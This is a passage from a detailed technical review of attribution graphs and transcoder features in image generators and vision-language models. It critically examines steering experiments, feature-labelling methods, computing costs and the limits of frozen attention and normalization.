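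For example, one prompt asks for a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, and another swaps their positions. The target of both graphs is an image feature in block 9 that responds to red. When the red house is on the left, the graph contains text features for "left" and none for "right". After the swap, it contains features for "right" instead, matching the red house's new position.

To test such a graph, the researchers multiply a feature's activation by a number α in the original FLUX model, at all positions and usually at all four steps. Setting α to 0 would delete the feature, but most of their experiments use much stronger changes, with α between −10 and −80 to suppress a feature and between 10 and 100 to amplify it. At α = −30, an activation of 2 becomes −60, which a feature with a ReLU can never reach. A change in the picture therefore shows that the feature's direction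 can control the picture, but is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength.

The researchers generated 80 images of such scenes from 16 prompts. Multiplying the "right" features by 10 and the "left" features by −10 put the red object in the right half of the image in 85 percent of cases. Suppressing "left" alone at the same strength put it there in 39 percent. When they instead amplified "left" and suppressed "right", 97.5 percent of the images kept their composition, as expected because the object was already on the left.

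The usable range of intervention strengths is narrow. Factors of 3 and −3 changed almost nothing, while factors of 30 and −30 made 59 of the 80 pictures unrecognizable. The researchers compared a wide range of strengths only in this experiment, so in the others it is hard to tell whether a failed intervention was too weak, too strong or aimed at the wrong feature.

### How do the graphs change from step to step?

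The researchers computed a graph at each of the four steps for each of 20 combinations of a prompt and a target in the image stream. On average, the share of total absolute arrow weight that came from sources in the text stream fell from 89.9 percent at the first step to 5.4 percent at the last. The proportion of arrows that connect the two streams fell from 14.9 to 2.0 percent.

They repeated the analysis on two other generators. FLUX.1[dev] has the same architecture as FLUX.1[schnell] but takes 50 steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 blocks with joint attention and takes 40 steps. For each model, the table shows the text stream's share at four matching noise levels, where 1 is pure noise.

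| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| about 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| about 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| about 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

In the FLUX models, most of the change happens between the first two rows. FLUX.1[dev] starts lower because six of its 20 target features were barely active in pure noise. Without those six, the two models' averages are nearly the same. The text share ended lower than it began for all 20 targets in both models, but it fell at every step for only 13 of them.

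Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium shifts in the same direction, but much less. About half of its attribution at the start of denoising, and 17 percent at the end, comes directly from the encoded prompt rather than from text features. The model uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two outputs. Its graphs cover only the run with the prompt.

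Some of this shift follows from how diffusion works. At the first step, the image stream contains only noise, so information about a cat has to come from the text. By the last step, the unfinished picture already shows a cat. The prompt still determines what the picture contains, but its influence now arrives through the image, so it appears in the graph as image attribution.

The two streams also do not cleanly separate the prompt from the picture. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that the text vectors take in information about the emerging image. Some of the text attribution that remains late in the process may therefore describe the picture. The graph also does not count the prompt's influence through the CLIP vector as text attribution.

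Three measurement choices make the percentages harder to interpret. The percentages cover all the arrows in a graph, including those between two text features, so they do not measure the text's share of the target's own preactivation. They also come from pruned graphs. Finally, the researchers traced each step at the patch where the target was strongest at that step, so the four graphs in a series may describe different parts of the picture.

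Suppressing features at different steps gives more direct evidence of when they affect the image. In a test on 36 images from 12 prompts, suppressing a group of text features for cats at α = −30 removed the cat from 72.2 percent of the images when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two. In a single example, suppressing the text features for watercolour early also removed the painted style, while suppressing them late had no visible effect.

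This result agrees with the graphs, but an early change also has the advantage that the network can build on the altered picture for two or three more steps, while a change at the last step has to erase a finished cat at once. The experiment shows that suppressing these text features late in the process no longer removes the cat. It does not test whether suppressing image features at that stage would.

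*Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2025) also says that the early steps set the layout and depend most on the prompt. It argues that such models give the prompt too little weight in those steps because they compute attention with the same query and key matrices at every step. A text share of 89.9 percent does not refute this, because the graphs take the attention weights as given and so cannot show whether the patches attended to the prompt enough.

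Image features are also most active at particular steps. In block 6, features for red and white areas were most active in the first two steps, and features for edges, diagonal lines and grids in the last two. This fits a process that places large areas of colour first and sharpens shapes afterwards.

### Removing a bat without touching the word

The simplest way to find features for steering is to see which ones are active on the relevant word. A graph can also reveal features that affect the concept but are inactive on the word itself. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the researchers selected five text features active on "baseball bat", which they call concept features. From the graph of one of these, they selected five more, which they call context features, that respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove".

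They suppressed each group at α = −15 in 48 images from 16 prompts, and annotators who did not know which group had been changed labelled the results. Suppressing the context features left an object that was shaped like a bat but not recognizable as one, often a plain wooden stick, in 87.5 percent of the images. Suppressing the concept features did this in only 27.1 percent, and more often (45.8 percent) removed the bat or turned it into something else, such as a ball. When they suppressed both groups, a recognizable bat remained in 2.1 percent of the images.

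The 87.5 percent figure depends heavily on who labels the images. A vision-language model labelled the same images and got 37.5 percent, because it counted many of the sticks as bats. With those labels, context features still produced this outcome more often than concept features, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

Amplifying context features can also bring out a meaning that the model represents weakly but does not draw. Given only "a bat", FLUX drew the flying animal on all five seeds, but the graph also contained baseball features with positive contributions. Amplifying the baseball context produced a baseball scene in 33 percent of 30 images at α = 30 and in 70 percent at α = 100.

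The researchers traced a watercolour feature in the same way. Its graph led back to features for clouds and steam, bright mixtures of colours, light haze and pastel shades, and had no nodes for the subject of the painting. Steering these features together weakened or strengthened the style without changing the cat in the picture. The researchers gave no count of successes, so the result is only illustrative.

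### A feature for dogs that holds back cats

In the graph of a cat feature in the image stream, the researchers found a text feature in block 7 that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative arrows. They suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. To test this, they used 12 scenes, each with a dog or a cat in the prompt, and generated 36 images for every intervention.

| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
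|---|---|---|
| cat | cat features at α = −60 | cat removed in 88.9% |
| dog | suppressor at α = −60 | cat appeared in 0% |
| dog | dog features at α = −60 | cat appeared in 2.8% |
| dog | dog features at α = −20, suppressor at α = −30 | cat appeared in 36.1% |

Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 of the 36 images but put a cat in only one. The combined intervention turned 13 of the 36 dogs into cats. Mazur and colleagues conclude that switching animals requires changing both the features for the dog and the feature that holds back the cat.

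They acknowledge that the comparison is confounded, because the dog features were at −60 when changed alone and at −20 in the combination. The stronger change may have damaged the picture so much that no animal could replace the dog, in which case a cat might have appeared more often at −20 even without the suppressor. Suppressing only the dog features at −20 would settle this, but the published results do not include that condition.

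The negative multiplier also makes the result harder to interpret, because it reverses and amplifies the suppressor's effect. Suppose the suppressor has activation 1 and a weight of −0.5 on a cat feature. Normally it subtracts 0.5, and deleting it would bring its contribution to zero, but at α = −30 it adds 15. A cat that appears under these conditions shows that the connection can affect the picture. Deleting both the suppressor and the dog features (α = 0) would be a better test of whether the suppressor normally keeps cats away.

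### Why does the stop sign turn red?

The red feature in block 10 receives most of its input from the text stream. Some comes from the word "red", some from features for nearby colours such as orange and purple, and some from features for objects that are usually red. When the prompt is for a white stop sign, the features on "stop sign" raise the red feature and those on "white" lower it. The sum is often positive, so the sign comes out red.

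The graph suggests that suppressing the red feature alone may not be enough, since the words "stop sign" still push the image toward red elsewhere. The researchers tested this on the white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 images each, at α = −80. Suppressing the red feature corrected only a minority of the images. When they also suppressed three of its sources, which respond to typically red objects, 26 to 30 of each set of 30 images had the requested colour.

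Changing four features might work better than changing one, however the other three are chosen. The researchers therefore ran a larger test in which most conditions used the red feature and three companions from the text stream. It covered eight prompts with 30 images each, and one annotator labelled the images without knowing the condition. For comparison, the researchers used three simple rules to select companions: those most active on the prompt's words, those that differed most from a neutral prompt, or those most often active together with the red feature across 48 prompts (co-activation).

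| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Companions by activation | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Companions by contrast | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Companions by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Companions from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph gave the requested colour 5.4 points more often than co-activation, but the difference is not statistically significant. Its main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, though this is also uncertain. When a vision-language model labelled the same images, the gap was only 2.5 points, which is not significant either.

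The damage was also very uneven. With the graph's companions, all 30 pictures of a blue strawberry lost the strawberry. In total, 33 of the 240 images (13.8 percent) lost their object, so the other seven prompts account for only about three. Mazur and colleagues suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognizable, so suppressing everything associated with red also removes the fruit. A set of prompts with two such fruits, or none, could have given a quite different average, so the 240 images are much weaker evidence than 240 separate prompts would be.

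The advantage was larger in the other generators. The researchers found new features in each model and had the vision-language model label the results. The next table includes only cases where the unmodified picture was red (83 to 111 per model).

| Model | Graph: requested colour / destroyed | Co-activation: requested colour / destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 79.3% / 13.5% | 72.1% / 18.0% |
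| FLUX.1[dev] | 81.9% / 7.2% | 62.7% / 31.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% / 33.3% | 41.4% / 57.6% |

Choosing features from the graph worked better than the competing rules in all three models, though it still destroyed a third of the objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These cases come from only five to seven prompts per model. Some of the advantage may also come from human judgment rather than the graph. The competing rules rank features automatically, whereas the researchers used the graph to find sources associated with red objects, so they had to decide what each feature means. Someone who chose three such features from a plain list of active ones might do equally well.

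An earlier version of the paper claimed that graph-guided interventions are substantially more precise and effective than standard SAE steering. The later version claims only that they do better than the three rules applied to features from the same transcoders. It did not test SAE steering methods from other work.

The researchers also used the colour graphs to study leakage, in which a colour spreads to the wrong object. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a blue feature contained some weak contributions from features for red. Amplifying these by 30 turned the blue object red in 25 percent of 80 images, but in 62.5 percent the surroundings turned red instead. This shows that red features can spread red around a picture, but not that they cause ordinary leakage. Suppressing them in pictures where the cup came out red would test that more directly.

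### Choosing between two reflection features

An attribution graph helped find a better feature for controlling reflections. A feature in block 12 of the image stream is active on reflections in water and mirrors, so it seems the obvious one to suppress. Its graph showed that its largest source by far was a similar feature in block 11, which the researchers guessed would be more specific to the reflection itself.

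They suppressed each feature in 85 images from 17 prompts. Suppressing the block 11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 images, and the water or mirror remained intact in 38 of those. Suppressing the block 12 feature removed or weakened the reflection in about as many images, 48, but the water or mirror remained intact in only 18 of them.

As a control, the researchers suppressed two other block 11 features whose contributions in the graph were about 1 percent as large. All 85 images stayed the same. The effect therefore depended on which feature they suppressed, not just on the block or the strength of the change. Most of the other case studies lack such a control.

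### Counting, negation and square wheels

Some errors persist even when the text stream contains relevant features. The researchers looked for a feature that represents the number of objects and found a candidate in block 14 of the image stream. It was about five times as active for five apples as for one, but roughly equally active for three and five, so it seems to indicate that there are several objects rather than how many there are.

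The text features were more specific, but only up to a point. For three apples, the graph contained mainly a feature for "three". For five, it contained features for every number from two to eight and for "several". The researchers then amplified one numeral at a time, at α = 30, in 80 images whose prompts asked for five objects:

| Numeral amplified | Average number of objects |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
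| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Larger numerals always produced more objects, but the average count never matched the numeral. Amplifying "five" made the pictures less accurate. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the model represents the order of numbers well and their exact values poorly. The blurred mixture of numerals for "five" could plausibly cause counting errors, but multiplying one numeral by 30 does not sharpen the mixture in any ordinary sense. Suppressing the neighbouring numerals while leaving "five" unchanged would come closer to testing this explanation.

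FLUX handles negation poorly and usually draws a cat when the prompt asks for a room without one. A text feature in block 10 that is active on "empty" is also active on "without", and its attribution graph traces back to other features for emptiness. Amplifying all of these features left the cat out of 10 of 80 images, compared with 7 of 80 without intervention. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80.

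The researchers infer that the text stream represents the negation correctly but that this information fails to reach the image stream. The experiment supports the claim that the cat features dominate the picture. It is less clear that the text stream represents the negation correctly. A feature that is active on phrases describing both an empty room and a room without a cat could be a general signal for emptiness, and the model could have no signal that the cat in particular should be missing.

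The prompt "a bicycle with square wheels" gave a similar result. The word "square" strongly reduced the activity of a text feature for roundness, but the wheels stayed round. Suppressing the roundness features further, at α = −80, had no effect. Amplifying features for angular shapes in the image stream drew square outlines around the wheels, which were still round.

The graphs cover only the first 16 of FLUX's 57 blocks, but the researchers judge these interventions by the finished picture. The instruction to draw square wheels might never reach the image stream, or it might reach it and then be overridden by the usual wheel shape in one of the 41 later blocks, which the graphs don't cover.

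## How do people decide what a feature means, and what does it cost?

Training gives a transcoder feature an index number, an encoder vector and a decoder vector, but no name. People or language models then give it a name, such as "Mars" or "typically red objects", based on what activates it. Readers rely on these names to follow a graph, so a wrong name can make correct arrows misleading.

### From examples to a name

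To name a feature, researchers run the model over a large dataset and save the inputs that activate the feature most. They look for what these inputs have in common and write a label. They then merge features with similar roles into a supernode.

To interpret features, Yang and colleagues searched 18,000 photographs from ImageNet, 10,000 pictures with questions from the Cauldron, and 10,000 passages of text. They also recorded how often, how strongly, and at which positions each feature was active. This was not always enough, so they collected 20 to 100 more pictures from the internet that resembled the one they were tracing. They report that 30 extra photographs of sea otters made the features in the otter graph much easier to interpret.

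Extra pictures of the same subject can also mislead. A feature for wet fur, or for any animal floating in water, would be active on most of the 30 photographs and could be mistaken for an otter feature. Pictures of wet dogs and swimming beavers would help rule this out.

### Why are image features harder to name?

In text, one word in context is often enough to suggest what a feature responds to, and a paragraph provides hundreds of such examples. A photograph of an otter at sea has 256 tokens, but many of them represent similar stretches of water. Yang and colleagues estimate that all 256 tokens of a typical picture may provide no more evidence about a feature's meaning than one text token. If so, their 28,000 pictures would provide about as much evidence as 14 of their 10,000 text passages.

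It is also hard to tell what activated a feature at an image token. Damianos and colleagues mapped each token back to its place in the picture. This is simple, but patching experiments by Kumar S and colleagues suggested that a token's position is a poor guide to its content. Yang and colleagues instead used attention rollout, which estimates how much each part of the picture contributed to each token.

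The method takes the last few layers of the vision encoder. In each layer, it selects the attention heads with the most concentrated attention and averages their weights into a matrix A. It then computes

Ã = (A + I) / 2

where the identity matrix I stands for the information that stays at its own position in the residual stream. Multiplying these matrices, with the last layer first, gives the share of each final token that traces back to each earlier position.

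Suppose a token over the sky gives weight 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to a token over the otter in the last layer. After the adjustment, these weights become 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that in the layer before, the adjusted weight on the otter patch is 0.1 for the sky token and 0.9 for the otter token. The otter patch's share of the final sky token is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. A heat map for this token would highlight the otter as well as the sky.

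The formula in Yang and colleagues' paper multiplies the matrices in the opposite order. This may be only a notation error, but code that followed the formula would generally produce wrong maps.

Yang and colleagues report that the maps are hard to read and sometimes miss the relevant region. They deliberately left the maps unprocessed, so noise may cause some of the difficulty. Even with cleaner maps, rollout would use only attention weights, which show where a token drew information from but not what that information was, and it would ignore any mixing in the encoder's earlier layers.

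The map is also specific to a token rather than a feature, so if one token activates both an otter feature and a water feature, both get the same map. Rollout covers only the vision encoder, so it misses information that image tokens exchange later, inside Gemma's language model. A feature in layer 20 may respond to information that reached its token after the vision encoder.

### Computing costs

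The table shows the costs that the two Gemma studies report. Where the papers give the time per layer or per group of GPUs, the totals are calculated from those figures.

| Task | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Training the transcoders of Yang and colleagues | about 480 H100-hours (8 GPUs for 60 hours) |
| Training the transcoders of Damianos and colleagues | about 240 A100-hours (7 hours for each of 34 layers) |
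| Attention maps for 28,000 pictures | about 2 H100-hours and 2 terabytes of storage |
| One graph for a simple question about a picture | 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Collecting activations for about 1,000 features | 20 H100-hours |

Collecting the evidence for the labels takes about 60 times as long as computing the graph, so Yang and colleagues examine only the features that appear in a particular graph. At the same rate, examining all 5.6 million features in their transcoders would take about 111,000 H100-hours, or nearly 13 years on one GPU.

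The actual compute needed could be much lower, because one pass over the data can collect examples for many features at once. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that splits the features among several workers. Each worker reads the data once and keeps only the strongest examples for its own features.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids collecting examples for each new feature. It inserts an SAE feature's decoder vector into a language model trained to describe such vectors in words. The method also worked on features outside its training data, but Meng and colleagues developed it for language models, not pictures.

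### Does a feature that responds to many words have many meanings?

To measure how specific their features are, Damianos and colleagues ran Gemma-3-4B on 10,000 examples from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and counted how many different tokens activated each feature in a layer. Of the 40,960 features, 4 were active on a single token and 45 were active on all 2,413 tokens. The table shows how the others were distributed.

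| Different tokens that activate the feature | Share of all features |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | 36.4% |
| 21 to 100 | 51.4% |
| 101 to 500 | 9.2% |
| 501 to 2,412 | 2.9% |

They conclude that features with a single meaning are rare and that the model represents information through overlapping sets of features. Rare tokens activated more features per layer than common ones (49.4 compared with 35.4), perhaps, they suggest, because specific concepts need larger combinations.

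The counts are weak evidence that the features are polysemantic, because a single concept can cover many words. A feature for dogs should be active on "dog", "dogs", "puppy" and "terrier", and a feature for colours on dozens of words. In later layers, a feature may also respond to the context instead of the word. One that promotes the word "ball" could be active on "the", "a" and "red" whenever "ball" is likely to come next. A feature active on only one word could still be polysemantic, for example if it responds to "bat" as both the animal and the sports equipment.

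A feature at the bottom of the table, active on more than 500 of 2,413 tokens, covers over a fifth of the vocabulary in the sample, so it probably represents something very general or several things at once. To find out which, someone would have to read the examples and judge whether one description fits them all, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for 50 random features of a text model. The table does not measure how specific features are at image positions, because image tokens have no vocabulary entries to count.

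### Automatic labels for pictures

A vision-language model can replace the person who inspects the top examples. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* tested this on SAE features from the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. In the standard method, the model receives the five pictures that activate a feature most and describes what they share. In the new method, the researchers give the model a blank white picture, add the feature's decoder vector at every position in the encoder, and ask the model what it sees. A third method combines the two by adding the vector while the model processes the top pictures.

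To score a label, they had an image generator draw pictures from it and compared how strongly these pictures and random photographs activated the feature. The table gives the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, where 0.5 is chance.

| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank picture with the feature added | 0.675 | 0.655 |
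| Top pictures, with active areas highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Top pictures gave better labels than the blank picture, but they also led to labels that named an animal when the feature responded to the background. For example, a feature for branches and berries got a label about a bird because birds often sat on the branches. The researchers examined the 300 features in each encoder for which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active area. For 125 of these, the label based on highlighted pictures made this error. Hiding the inactive areas reduced the number to 23 in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3. The error is probably less common among other features, since the researchers chose these 300 because the methods differed most on them. People who label features from top examples could make the same mistake.

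*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) checks feature descriptions using two copies of MedGemma 27B. One copy describes a feature from five of its top images, and the other sees the same images and tries to pick the right description out of five. This tests whether the description fits those images, but not whether it predicts what else activates the feature.

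Both studies label SAE features rather than the transcoder features in a graph of Gemma's language model. The first study works entirely inside the vision encoder.

### ADAG: grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and naming of nodes in a graph. Its experiments trace MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, although the method would work for either. It describes each neuron with two lists of numbers. One estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each likely output.

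Two neurons belong together if their input lists and their output lists are both similar. The program sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. If the input lists have a similarity of 0.9 and the output lists 0.3, the result is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.45. If the output lists have opposite signs, the result is zero, so a neuron that promotes "Austin" will rarely end up in a group with one that suppresses it. The program averages these scores over many prompts and divides the neurons into as many groups as the researchers choose.

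One language model then writes a description of each group, and another uses only that description to predict the group's numbers. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers. For eight groups that people made by hand for the Dallas prompt, the model's descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average and an expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison favours the model because the researchers chose the best of its 20 attempts using this same score.

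The researchers also tested the groups by removing or doubling a group's activity. Without these changes, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful medical advice in 28 percent of its answers to a prompt about a user who has forgotten which pills to take. The table shows how often it did so after each change.

| Label of the group | Removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
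| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaved as its label suggests. But removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, although the label suggests that removing it would make such advice more common. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the amount of harmful advice. The groups clearly affect the answers, but their labels don't reliably indicate the direction of the effect.

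### Probe prompting: testing features on new sentences

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026, revised from a 2025 paper), Birardi and Paulo name a feature by testing it on a few new sentences. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes sentences with the same structure, such as one about the capital of Texas and one about a major city there. A program records where each feature is most active and applies fixed rules. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80 percent of the sentences gets that word as its name.

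Another rule covers features that promote a word before it appears. On the original prompt, one such feature peaked on "is", so it looked like a feature for that word. In the new sentences, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so the program named it "Say (capital)". Features with the same name and role form a supernode.

To test the labels, the researchers suppressed the features for one answer, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model switched to the second answer. They compared the labelled features with an equal number of random ones from the same layers and with the most influential features in the graph. The table shows how often the second answer appeared.

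| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author who created a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These success rates count only the best result for each pair, after the researchers tried seven combinations of supernodes and, where necessary, several strengths. Random features were tested the same way, so the large gap is still good evidence that the names capture something about what the features do.

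In a smaller test, they tried to change the answers for 49 other states to Austin. This worked in 40 cases with the program's supernodes and in 38 with human-made ones. However, humans had labelled only the Texas features, and the program had labelled the other state's features in both conditions.

Excluding the swap tests, the program takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on an L4, a relatively small GPU. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read a graph.

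As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tried ADAG or probe prompting on images. ADAG's experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B with text, and Birardi and Paulo used Gemma-2-2B with English prompts. Probe prompting would be harder to adapt because its rules depend on a list of 87 English function words and do not transfer cleanly even to French. ADAG's calculation would work for image tokens, but the model that writes the descriptions would need to know what each token represents, the problem that attention rollout failed to solve.

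### Do the public tools cover images?

Google's Gemma Scope 2 is the largest public collection of trained features for Gemma 3. It contains SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the five models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained them on text like that used to train Gemma 3 and adjusted some with chat data, but did not use images. The transcoders for the 4-billion-parameter model can still run at image positions, but the published evaluations use text, so their accuracy there is unknown.

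Google's *Gemma Scope 2* has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion models, both of which Google released as text-only. The download page for the 4-billion model also lists a folder for cross-layer transcoders, but according to the same page, they exist only for the two smallest models. T5Gemma 2 can also cause confusion because it comes in similar sizes and accepts images, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* describes, but it has a different architecture and Gemma Scope 2 does not cover it.

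Researchers can train a cross-layer transcoder for another model with CLT-Forge, which also labels the features, computes graphs through *circuit-tracer* and displays them. Draye and colleagues used it on Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, and compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. They tested the library only on this model and GPT-2, neither of which accepts images.

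Size is a major obstacle to doing the same for Gemma-3-4B. The Llama transcoder's decoder vectors alone contain about 18 billion parameters, far more than the model it was trained to imitate. A Gemma transcoder with the same number of features per layer would need about 100 billion decoder parameters, because Gemma has 34 layers and longer vectors.

Neuronpedia is a public website where people can browse features, along with their labels and strongest examples, and compute and annotate attribution graphs. Birardi and Paulo used it to compute their graphs and measure activations. Tools of this kind usually collect examples for every feature in advance, which Yang and colleagues found too resource-intensive for images. To trace images, researchers can instead start from the transcoders and code that Yang and colleagues published for Gemma-3-4B, but they would have to label most of the features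 themselves.

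## What does an attribution graph leave out?

An attribution graph is an incomplete account of the model, even if every feature in it is labeled correctly. To build the graph, researchers hold some operations fixed, treat the transcoders' errors as constants, leave parts of the network untraced, and explain one output at a time. Some of these simplifications omit more for images than for text.

### Why did the model attend to that token?

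Because an attribution graph takes its attention weights from a single run, it cannot show why information moved from one token to another. It also treats the weights as fixed, although changing a feature can change them.

In the Mars example, the graph predicts that deleting V, the feature for a red planet, lowers M to 1.0 and the logit for "Mars" from 6.0 to 2.0. Suppose the attention head feeding M divides its attention between the image token and the word "planet". Without V, the head attends less to the image token and more to the word, so the virtual weight from T to M rises from 0.2 to 0.4. M is then 3 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6, and the logit is 1.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.9. The graph overestimates the drop by 0.9.

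An attribution graph sometimes leaves out the whole explanation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) write that frozen attention makes the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, it correctly chooses option B, and the graph contains a strong arrow from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. The arrow is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the model chose B over A or C.

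The same gap affects image generators. To draw a red house and a blue car, FLUX has to bring "red" to the patches of the house and "blue" to those of the car. A graph for a house patch can show that "red" contributed to it. But it is largely the attention pattern that sends each colour to the right object, and the graph takes that pattern as given. Colour leakage may be a failure of this step. Mazur and colleagues say that explaining the attention weights is a separate, harder problem, and leave it to future work.

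### Tracing attention back to features

Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs with a method called QK attribution, after the queries and keys that determine attention. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is

score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where x(q) is the residual stream at the token that receives information, x(k) is the residual stream at the token that supplies it, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. An SAE rewrites each of the two vectors as a sum of features plus an error. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for each pair of features:

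a(i) a(j) · f(i)ᵀ W f(j)

Here a(i) and f(i) are the activation and direction of a feature at the receiving token, and a(j) and f(j) are the same quantities for a feature at the supplying token. The score is the sum of these terms and some terms for errors and constants.

In the Mars example, suppose the image token has a score of 2.05 and the word "planet" has a score of 1.20. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.70 and 0.30. Suppose also that 1.25 of the image token's score comes from V paired with a feature at M's position that is active when the model has to name a planet. Deleting V lowers the image token's score to 0.80, and the weights become 0.40 and 0.60. The list of terms shows that the word's weight doubled because the image token's score lost the term containing V.

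Researchers also need to know which heads to examine, which is difficult with transcoders because one arrow can pass through heads in several layers. With 8 heads per layer, a path across 10 layers can go through one head or none in each layer, giving 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing SAE features in the residual stream at every layer, so that no arrow crosses more than one layer of attention. They can then calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow.

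Without transcoders, the arrows through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. Two other designs used features to replace or describe the output of the attention stage. In both, errors built up across the layers, and error nodes came to dominate the graphs.

For the question about World War II, the method showed that the important heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The model's choice shifted when the researchers weakened this feature on option B and strengthened it on another option.

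An arrow in an attribution graph can also leave out the role of the attention heads that carry it. A model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on the word "banana" led to a feature for whether the statement was plausible or wrong, but the "banana" features didn't explain why the answers differed. The difference was in the heads. One group attends to "banana" when the colour matches, and another does so when it doesn't. When the researchers strengthened a red feature and weakened a yellow one only in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A vision-language model might use similar heads to compare a blue banana with the yellow ones it learned about in training, in which case the existing graphs would miss the comparison.

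QK attribution still leaves parts of attention unexplained. The softmax makes tokens compete, so a full explanation of why a head attended to one token includes why it did not attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues can see every token's score but have to search by hand for the ones that mattered. In many models, the scores also depend on positional information that is not in the residual stream.

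As of October 2026, nobody appears to have applied QK attribution to image tokens. Kamath and colleagues' examples are all text prompts. Two other approaches also come from work on language models. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella look for the few directions in the activations that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a head's scores into interpretable parts and measures how much they leave unexplained. HeadVis, a tool on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, displays feature attributions for attention heads. It has a demo for Gemma 3, the traced vision-language model's family.

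The method would take more computation for image generation. In FLUX, 1,536 text and image tokens all attend to one another, so each head computes about 2.4 million attention scores per block. With 80 active features at each token, a single score involves 6,400 feature pairs. Researchers would only need to examine the scores behind the strongest arrows, but they would first have to train SAEs on both the text and image residual streams.

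### Frozen normalization

Attribution graphs also treat the number that normalization divides each vector by as fixed, so they leave out how an intervention changes it. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, turns the second entry into 0.8. If an experimenter deletes the feature that supplied the 3, the length falls to 4 and the second entry becomes 1.0, but the graph still divides by 5 and predicts 0.8.

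A single feature usually contributes little to a vector's length, so this assumption should cause smaller errors than frozen attention. It becomes riskier when an intervention multiplies a feature by −30 or −80, as many of the FLUX experiments do. The feature may then dominate the vector, and normalization will shrink the rest of it.

### How much ends in error nodes?

Tracing also stops at error nodes. To see how much this matters, Mazur and colleagues measured where the target feature's input came from in 86 pruned graphs from their case studies on FLUX.1[schnell]. The table shows the averages.

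| Source | 51 image features | 35 text features |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Prompt embeddings or noisy image | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Contributions too small to record | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Nodes and arrows removed by pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

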